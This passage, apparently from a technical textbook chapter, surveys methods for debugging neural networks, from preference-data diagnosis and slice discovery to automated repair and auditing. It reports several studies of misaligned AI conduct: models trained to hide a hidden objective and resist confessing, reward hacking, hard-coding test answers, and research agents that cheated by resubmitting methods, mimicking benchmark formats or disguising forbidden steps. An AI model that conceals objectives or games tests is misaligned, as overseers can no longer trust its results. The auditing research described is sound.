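That additional training, called post-training, is a good place to look for the source of a behaviour in a finished language model. It often uses preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the model learns to make answers like the chosen one more probable. Training reinforces anything that tends to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. As with the table shortcut, the model may learn the wrong thing even when the labels are fair.

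In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for such lessons in the data before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder to record which internal features of a language model were active in each answer in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. The model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions. They grouped related features, then searched for kinds of data in which a group was unusually common in either the chosen or the rejected answers. Unlike the test for a suspected rule, this search doesn't require the developer to name the shortcut first.

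Each such imbalance can be used to predict what the model will learn. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after training. Predictions based on features of the answers accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), while those based on particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). The lower figure is less surprising given that a kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the predictions would hold for prompts unlike the training data.

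One prediction concerned safety. Some of Dolci's chosen answers comply with unsafe requests, and after training on the dataset the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests. Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. Filtering removes the examples that teach the behaviour. Reward shaping leaves them in and changes what they reward:

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at best stop the data from teaching something, whereas a large λ pushes the model the other way.

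Rarer behaviours were harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues predicted that training on Dolci would make the model more likely to flatter users who asked about speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and invent links on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after training. The best repair reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

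Repairs also affected habits they weren't meant to change. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce a single formatting habit, such as bold type, the model usually cut back on others too, including tables and emojis. Repairs based on the sparse autoencoder's features were more selective but less effective overall.

They had more success with planted failures, where they knew the cause. They rewrote the answers for 5% of the prompts to show a trait, such as overconfidence or a fondness for goblins. To detect a trait, they took the difference between a model's average activations on answers that showed it and on neutral answers, then measured how far the activations on other text pointed in that direction. One affected model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of test questions. Most repairs substantially reduced the planted traits, although deleting only the flagged words worked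 less well for diffuse traits like overconfidence.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Mentions of goblins had also spread through OpenAI's models without anyone planting them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nobody could point to a failed test or a particular change in the training program. A single goblin in a metaphor is harmless, so the problem was visible only across many answers.

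The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers that the models had produced during training and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers containing those words.

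That explains why goblins appeared in Nerdy answers, but not why they appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It proposes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the resulting answers became examples for later training, and the model then used the words even more. The training examples for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

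OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account gives no figures for a model trained after all these changes. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once users could no longer select the personality, but this doesn't show what the model would have learned from different data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction discouraging such mentions in its coding tool, Codex. There is fairly strong evidence that the reward contributed to the goblin mentions, but how much it contributed is unknown.

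### When no single example is to blame

Searching for the examples behind a failure may be a mistake if thousands of them each contributed a little. Deleting the single worst sentence would not get rid of the goblins, for example. The scores may also be too unstable for such a search, since a block of text that does harm in one training run may do none in the next. Lee and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens and got accurate predictions for the run that the scores came from. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09).

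A developer can instead score groups of examples. Lee and colleagues used training data that was half web text and half arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", procedures in words, and computer code. Patterns at the group level did recur from run to run. Worked examples and single facts appeared at more than twice the expected rate among both the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful scores.

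Adding up the scores in each group would still have been misleading, because the helpful and harmful scores largely cancelled and worked examples appeared to make almost no difference on average. Lee and colleagues therefore also deleted whole groups. They started from a point where the 152-million-weight model solved 17 of the 200 test problems, continued training without one group, and averaged the results over three runs.

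| Deleted from further training | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks, for comparison | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 143.7 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Deleting the group whose scores averaged nearly zero made performance collapse. The two results are compatible because the scores describe small changes over 100 steps, while the deletion removed an eighth of the data for eight full passes. The test problems also used the same format as the worked examples, so part of the collapse may have come from the model not learning how to write down an answer, rather than from weaker arithmetic.

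Deleting a group is more reliable than adding up scores, but it can miss a cause when several groups have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues filtered the questionable fan fiction out of the preference data, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a larger collection of such stories in the data from an earlier stage of training, and suggest that related examples in the preference data had amplified what the model had already learned. If either of two groups is enough to produce a behaviour, deleting only one has no effect, and a developer could wrongly rule out both. Deleting combinations of groups would reveal this, but ten groups have 1,023 combinations, and each needs its own training run.

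## Combining attribution, rules and data diagnosis

Deleting one suspected group of training examples and retraining takes only a few runs, but the developer first needs to know which group to suspect. Attribution, extracted rules and behavioural tests can all help identify one. Each often misleads on its own, so it makes sense to use them in sequence and catch mistakes from earlier steps in later ones.

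### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure starts with a collection of failures and ends with a repaired network. The last column shows how much of each step software can do today.

| Step | What it passes on | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group failures into slices | Sets of inputs that seem to share a problem | Software, but people check that each set makes sense |
| 2. Compute attributions within each slice | Words, image regions or internal features that keep scoring high | Software, once a person has chosen the baseline and the output to explain |
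| 3. State the common cause as a rule | A prediction of when the network will fail | Mostly people, though a language model can draft the rule |
| 4. Test the rule on new inputs made to break it | A rule that survived, or a reason to go back to step 2 | Software if a program can check the answers, otherwise people |
| 5. Find the training examples that support the rule | Examples to correct, remove or outweigh | Software scores the examples, and people judge whether they are at fault |
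| 6. Repair the network | A changed network | Software, after a person has decided what should change |
| 7. Test again, including on what worked before | Evidence that the failure is gone and nothing else broke | Software runs the tests that people have chosen |

To diagnose the medal failure, a developer could shuffle the rows of every table, collect the questions that Neural Programmer now gets wrong, and notice that many are about medals. Attribution would give "gold" and the column match high scores for the choice of *first*. This suggests the rule that the network takes the top row if the question names a medal that is also a column. To test the rule, the developer could ask "how many gold medals did Norway win" about a table with Norway in the middle. If the network answers correctly, the rule is too broad, and the developer might narrow it to questions that contain "most".

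The developer then counts how many medal tables in the training data have the winner in the top row, adds shuffled copies with the correct answers, and retrains the network. The final test needs shuffled tables and questions such as "who came right after Turkey", to catch a network that has learned to ignore row order altogether.

Most of the manual work in combining these tools is converting one tool's output into a form the next can use. Attribution scores individual words, but rules are made of conditions, so someone has to decide which words belong together. Data attribution needs a measurable target, so the developer has to turn a rule written in English into a quantity such as the average loss on a set of questions that the rule covers.

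Some programs already combine several steps. *TRUE* (2026) analyses how language models reason. It groups similar problems and has a language model compare wrong solutions with correct ones to describe what went wrong. It then adds each suspected fault to problems the analysed model had solved, removes it from problems that model had failed, and estimates how much each fault contributes to the errors.

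### Finding slices

A slice is a coherent subset of the data on which a network does worse than on the rest. *Domino* (2022) defines "worse" with a threshold. If performance means accuracy, the condition is

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside it − ε,

where ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. This condition is easy to meet without learning anything. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, a random set of misclassified pictures has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent. The members of a useful slice have to share something that an expert would recognise.

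Many methods cluster inputs by their activations in the network and report the clusters with many errors. They use data the network was not trained on because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

Domino clusters pictures in a space produced by CLIP, a separate network that maps both pictures and text into that space. Domino can therefore look up a phrase that describes each cluster. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that such descriptions come from an auxiliary model and may not match the logic of the network being debugged. For example, CLIP might label a cluster "dogs in snow" when the debugged network is reacting to low contrast.

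*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups inputs on which the same training examples had a similar influence, as estimated by influence functions. Each group, or slice, can therefore be traced directly to training examples. The user still has to work out which feature of those examples caused the errors.

A slice can also mislead if it contains only part of a concept. Suppose a program reports a cluster of 20 pictures of dogs in snow, 15 of them misclassified. The dataset might contain another 280 such pictures outside the cluster, with only 15 errors among them. The error rate for dogs in snow would then be 30 in 300, or 10%, which may be no higher than for other dogs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that this happens often and offers a tool that collects all the examples meeting a stated criterion. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a similar check into the search.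 A language model helps propose failure patterns, and a second model verifies them on the pictures.

People can also help, with a moderate amount of labeling. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses which errors to show an annotator, who confirms whether they belong to the same slice. This method achieved competitive accuracy on several slices of toxic comments using 2% to 10% of the available labels.

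### Searching for failures with ProbeLLM

All these methods depend on the examples the developer has. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write new questions to find the weaknesses of another. It starts from questions in an existing benchmark and extends them in two ways. A "macro" step produces a question on a topic unlike those covered so far. A "micro" step changes details of an earlier question, such as names, to see whether the failure recurs.

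To decide which earlier question v to extend, ProbeLLM computes

E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u)/N(v)).

N(v) is the number of times ProbeLLM has extended question v, and E(v) is how many of the resulting questions the tested model got wrong. u is the question from which v came, and β sets how much to favour less explored questions. Suppose β = 1 and N(u) = 12. A question extended 10 times with 8 failures scores 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30, while one extended twice with 1 failure scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. ProbeLLM picks the second question, although its failure rate is lower, because two results are weak evidence of that rate.

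It uses only questions with answers that a program can verify, and the question-writing model can run code or search the web to establish them. Another step turns the failures into failure modes:

1. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one.
2. The program clusters the failures by the question and this description together, so that questions on one topic can end up in different clusters if the model failed in different ways.
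3. A language model receives a few typical failures from each cluster, along with failures at its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. From these, it writes a description of the failure mode.

The pairs help in stating a rule because they show where the failure stops. A description based only on failures would probably be too broad.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on questions generated from five benchmarks, and the models got between 31% and 90% of them wrong. When the search targeted Llama-3.1-8B, the model got 71% to 90% wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of the questions from an earlier program, AutoDetect. These rates measure how well the search finds hard questions, and users would encounter far fewer failures. The search also separated failures into more groups than the original benchmarks did.

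| Tested model | Clusters from benchmarks (average size) | Clusters from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral-14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

For Llama, both sets of clusters contain about 240 failures in total, so the larger number of clusters doesn't come from collecting more failures. It may come partly from the search itself, because the micro step writes close variants of one question, and these form a small, tight cluster. Such a cluster shows that a failure persists when names are changed, but its size is weak evidence of how common the failure is in ordinary use.

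Many failures also fitted no pattern. The noise rate, presumably the share of failures left outside every cluster, was 37% for Llama and 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama figure is better than AutoDetect's 60.9%, but a developer would still have many unexplained failures.

ProbeLLM covers steps 1 and 4 well and drafts the rule for step 3. It doesn't use attribution, so its rules describe the questions a model fails on, not what happens inside the model. Like slice discovery, it also starts from wrong answers, so it would have missed the medal question while the table was still sorted.

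### How many flagged patterns are real

This kind of search can easily produce more suspected faults than anyone has time to investigate, and most of them may be false. Suppose there are 200 candidate patterns, of which 5 are real faults. Attribution flags 80% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones. The developer then tests each flagged pattern by changing inputs, which confirms 90% of the real faults tested and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones.

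| Stage | Real patterns | False patterns | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5 | 195 | 2.5% |
| Flagged by attribution | 4 | 19.5 | 17% |
| Also passed by the input test | 3.6 | 0.98 | 79% |

Even with a fairly good error rate, attribution leaves the developer with about five false alarms for every real fault, because it starts with so many false candidates. The input test removes nearly all of these false alarms but also loses another 0.4 real faults on average.

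The input test alone would do better than attribution alone, keeping 4.5 real patterns and 9.75 false ones, so 32% of those kept would be real. But a developer would have to run it on all 200 candidates instead of about 24. If inputs are easy to change, as short questions are, a developer may do well to test every candidate first and use attribution only to explain those that remain.

The 79% depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the false patterns that pass the attribution test also pass the input test. Then 9.75 false patterns remain along with the 3.6 real ones, and only 27% of the remaining patterns are real. If all of those false patterns pass the input test, the share is 3.6/23.1, or 16%, slightly lower than before that test.

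Errors of this kind are easy to introduce. A developer might compute attributions with a black baseline and then check them by covering part of the picture with a black square. If the network reacts strongly to black squares, that part would get a high attribution score and covering it would cause a large drop in output, even if the network had never used it. Pasting the part into other pictures is a more independent check.

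Using one language model for several steps carries the same risk. In ProbeLLM's main experiments, GPT-5.2 writes the questions, judges the answers and describes the errors. If it is wrong about a fact, it could mark a correct answer as a failure and then convincingly describe a mistake that was never made. Running code and searching the web should prevent many such errors, and Huang and colleagues report that people confirmed the quality of the questions and judgments.

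A developer can use patterns known to be false to measure whether attribution and the input test share errors. They do if the input test passes a higher proportion of the false patterns that attribution flagged than of the ones it didn't flag.

### Clustered heatmaps: a watermark and a blue border

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, grouped images by their heatmaps, a method that can reveal a shortcut even when a classifier labels every image correctly. They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both performed very well on the test set.

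For some pictures of horses, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was characteristic of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had little effect on the deep network.

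They had found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. To automate the search, they developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and links the heatmaps that look alike. It then divides the resulting network into groups with few links between them.

The analysis found four groups for horses. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and similar surroundings. The remaining two contained the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The method recovered the known shortcut but split it into two groups because it compares heatmaps by position.

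The better evidence for clustering comes from the deep network, where it exposed something Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The clusters for aeroplanes drew attention to the borders of the pictures. Because the network accepts only square inputs, a program had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding, and changing it strongly affected the output.

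A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether the model relied on the horse or on a shortcut. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) speeds this up by scoring how clearly the clusters in a class separate, so people can start with the strangest ones. But no cluster stands out when a shortcut appears in every image of a class. For example, if every bird in the training data appears in front of a sky, all the heatmaps for birds look similar.

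*Debugging Learning Algorithms Understanding and Correcting Machine Learning Models* (Anders, 2024) extended the method from finding shortcuts to correcting them. It added two techniques that use the cluster labels to verify and reduce a network's reliance on an artifact. The work also produced ready-made software that combines attribution and clustering for image classifiers. Zennit computes the attributions, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the clusters.

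Anders also proved that someone can change a network's attributions arbitrarily without changing its outputs on the known data, so developers should be cautious about relying on this chain alone. The thesis proposes a way to make attribution more robust against such changes.

### From activations to training data

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example from the model's system card, a distressed person drinking vodka at three in the morning writes in English, and the model answers in Russian.

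The researchers examined the model's activations as it read this message. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia activated at the word "next", several words before "vodka". A second tool, which describes activations in English, called the text "broken English, likely translated from Russian". In each of five conversations that switched to a different language, the model represented that language long before writing in it.

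The system card's account of the fault doesn't name a cause in the training data, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They report that descriptions of the activations led them to malformed training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. A model can reduce its loss on such examples by detecting signs of translation and inferring the original language. It would then do the same when people write slightly unusual English.

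The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

so an explanation does well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. That doesn't make all of it true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often get the theme right and the details wrong, for instance by naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty.

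*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why training can leave false claims in explanations. It tested whether an explanation could be matched to the right activation among 40. The original explanations were matched correctly 95.0% of the time, and copies with one claim changed to a false one were matched correctly 94.9% of the time. The false claim barely affected the reconstruction, so training does little to remove it.

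Other evidence was therefore important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, which rules out the most obvious trigger. The autoencoder feature matched the written descriptions, but both tools use the same model's activations, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on inputs. The malformed examples are the most convincing evidence because anyone with access to the data can check them.

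Anthropic states in its summary that these examples caused the switching. This is very plausible. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the examples and count the switches in each version.

### Repairs and their side effects

Once developers know the cause, they can change the data and retrain, edit the network's internal features, or add a rule outside the network. These repairs differ mainly in how much other behavior they can disrupt.

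Retraining on better data removes the reason for learning the shortcut, so it can fix forms of the failure that nobody has listed. But it can also change every weight in the network and affect other behavior. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, they reduced others as well. The way the data is changed also matters. Deleting the tagged horse pictures would remove a fifth of the horses, along with anything else those pictures had in common. Cutting out the tags, or pasting them onto pictures from every class, would keep the horses and make the tag useless as a clue.

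The side effects can be small if the additional training is short. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures found by ProbeLLM, the models improved on similar questions, and their scores on held-out parts of the original benchmarks stayed stable. The gains increased with the number of training examples up to about 150 to 200. Larger sets did slightly worse, possibly because the models overfit to a narrow set of failures.

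Editing an internal feature needs no new data and takes effect immediately, but it affects everything the feature does. For instance, the feature that ranked first in OpenAI's latent attribution study may well have harmless uses that a developer would lose by suppressing it. Edits can also work only partly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit" into a plan for "mouse", the edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". They intended this as a test of cause and effect, which is probably the best use of such edits.

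Some methods retrain the network with a correction aimed at its internal components. *Model Doctor* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identifies which filters in an image classifier matter for each class when the network is confident, then trains the network further with a penalty on the influence of all other filters. The paper reports accuracy gains of 1% to 5% across 16 networks and describes the method as completely automatic.

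However, this could preserve a shortcut. If a network confidently recognises birds by the sky, the filters for sky count as the right ones for "bird" and are not penalised. A second penalty targets the background directly, but people must mark roughly where the object is. Higher accuracy on an ordinary test set would not show whether the network still relied on the shortcut.

A rule outside the network can correct an error without changing the weights. For Neural Programmer, a few lines of code could replace *first* with *max* whenever the question contains "most". Questions without that word would get the same answers as before, so the developer would only have to retest those that contain it. The rule would also be easy to remove. But it would miss "which nation came top for golds", and it might cause wrong answers to questions about the "most recent" winner in a table sorted by date.

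An instruction in a language model's prompt resembles an outside rule but lacks this advantage. OpenAI's instruction to avoid mentioning goblins becomes part of the model's input and could affect any answer, including a reply to a user who wants a story about goblins.

An average score can hide the side effects of any repair. If a repair fixes 30 answers and breaks 25 others, the developer may notice only the net gain of five. Comparing each answer before and after the repair reveals the 25 new failures. The developer also needs to compare against a network retrained without the repair, to see how many answers change by chance.

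### Automated repair

AI agents can now carry out much of the work in steps 6 and 7. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent further trains language models to reduce failures such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from Anthropic in August 2026, covered ten failures, including deception, hallucination, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

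For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use benchmark data.

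The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while the ordinary average would be 50%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. This scoring discourages repairs that work for only one form of a failure.

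In Anthropic's summary, the final scores range from 26% to 96%. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further test, the treated models did better than the untreated ones in almost all of the simulated conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

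To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if a model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below that of the original model. This standard is lenient because a real loss can be too small to separate the two intervals. They acknowledge that the methods may have harmed untested abilities.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers.

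This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing its score and could not revise it. This was a severe disadvantage because the scoring rule gives zero to an idea that fails on one benchmark, and an agent would have adjusted such an idea. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

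The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would on average be about 8 points too high. Luck therefore can't explain the 65-point gap, but the opportunity to revise might explain much of it. A fairer test would give people the same evaluator and number of attempts.

A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

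In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of roughly 2,400 training examples brought the model to 65% on the alignment test, compared with 72% for the released version. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study.

The agents needed only a score that went up when the failure became rarer, not an explanation of why the model failed, and for many well-known failures that seems to be enough. This approach would not have helped with the blue border around the aeroplanes, because no benchmark measured that problem until someone had found it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a main obstacle for the same reason. Grouping failures, attributing them and testing a rule can supply the missing benchmark, which agents could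 then use to search for a repair.

A bad benchmark would mislead both the agents and their supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result. A repair could fail this way if the same mistaken rule produced both the training examples and the test. The model would then pass the retest while still having the original failure.

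## Testing whether debugging tools help their users

A debugging tool is useful if someone using it finds or fixes more failures than an equally skilled person who puts in the same effort without it. Ribeiro and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving CheckList's list of capabilities to only some of their testers. Most of the measures in earlier sections, such as fidelity and the linear datamodeling score, cover only a tool's output, not how well a person can act on it.

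An accurate tool can make its user worse off. Suppose a developer who tries out questions by hand finds a certain fault 30% of the time in half an hour, and 50% of the time in an hour. A tool takes half an hour to run and read, and its suggestions include the right fault 60% of the time. The developer spends the other half hour testing by hand. If the developer always recognises the right suggestion, the chance of finding the fault within the hour is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. If the developer recognises it only one time in three, the chance with the same tool is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, which is lower than the 50% from an hour of testing by hand.

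### Planted failures and natural ones

Tests of usefulness usually rely on planted failures, such as the bamboo backgrounds and the star-shaped trojans.

A planted failure may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model further on one narrow behaviour changes only a small and readable part of its activations. A habit that grows over several rounds of training, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did, may leave a more diffuse trace. Bhalla and colleagues also repaired the traits they had planted more successfully than traits learned from a real preference dataset.

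A planted failure can also be harder to find than an unplanted one, such as ChatGPT's goblins, because researchers often train the model to hide the planted failure.

Tests on planted failures could still show which tool is best if planting made every failure easier to find by the same amount. The greater danger is that a tool detects the way researchers planted the failure and wouldn't help find a natural one. A developer could guard against this by also testing tools on old natural failures, for instance by giving investigators a model from before anyone had noticed its fault. The investigators, whether people or language models, would have to be unaware of the fault.

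### From four teams to 56 models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how training awards them (reward hacking), and further training had taught it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues write that three of the four teams found the objective.

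People can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped. If one team fails for reasons unrelated to its tools, there is a one in four chance that it is the team with a given set of tools. The same people also can't repeat the test with different tools, because they already know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the teams with an agent, a language model that acts on its own and starts each investigation afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, show up in many answers. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

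Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either sample conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 documents that describe it. Asking a model about its behaviour often produced a confession, so they trained the models against confessing, again in two ways. The weaker method trained the models to imitate answers without a confession, and the stronger one also penalised answers that contained one. These combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

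The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the next user message instead of an answer. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. Each tool has a basic version, where the agent writes every prompt itself, and an automated version, where a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

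| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic version of any of these three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which shifts activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

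This is the comparison that the definition of usefulness requires, except that the effort was not quite equal. The 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' own output, so an agent with an automated tool benefited from many more prompts than it had to write. A fairer control would let the agent without a tool chat until it had used as much computation as the agent with one.

Automated text completion, the best tool, also seems to have benefited from how the failures were planted. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 descriptions of its own misbehaviour may well generate another when it continues a plain text, but natural failures are rarely described in so many documents.

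On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and were more strongly trained not to confess, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a future model with a natural fault, so a tool should work on several groups before anyone relies on it.

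### Why accurate tools did not always help

Some tools contained the right information but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it partly to the agent neglecting tools. The agent never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words that the model would probably have chosen anyway. The automated versions helped because they left less for the agent to decide.

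Other tools drew the agent away from tests that would have worked. Petri's summaries helped it find models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, the summaries reduced the agent's successes from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

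The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model passes the tests for an impossible programming problem by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The 200 participants who looked for unknown shortcuts in X-rays had similar trouble with heatmaps.

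The sparse autoencoder clearly helped with one document-trained model, which opposes laws on AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, this model was one of twelve that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, so the gain might be smaller on a new model. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with automated prefilling and in 15 of 16 with automated text completion.

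The model that favours Anthropic's researchers is a better example because it was not among those twelve. Chat alone rarely revealed the behaviour, and none of the tools that read or change activations helped. With automated user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. Both versions had the weaker training against confessing. The model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies.

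These results may reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, more than the limits of the tools. A stronger agent or an experienced person might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

Sheshadri and colleagues could check the agent's guesses because they had planted the answers. A developer with a natural failure needs some other way to find out that an explanation is wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a debugging claim must be falsifiable, meaning that a test could in principle disprove it. For a claim about a network's internals, this requires:

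- a stable unit, such as an internal feature that plays the same role in different contexts;
- a predicted effect of changing that unit;
- a clear criterion for deciding whether the prediction failed.

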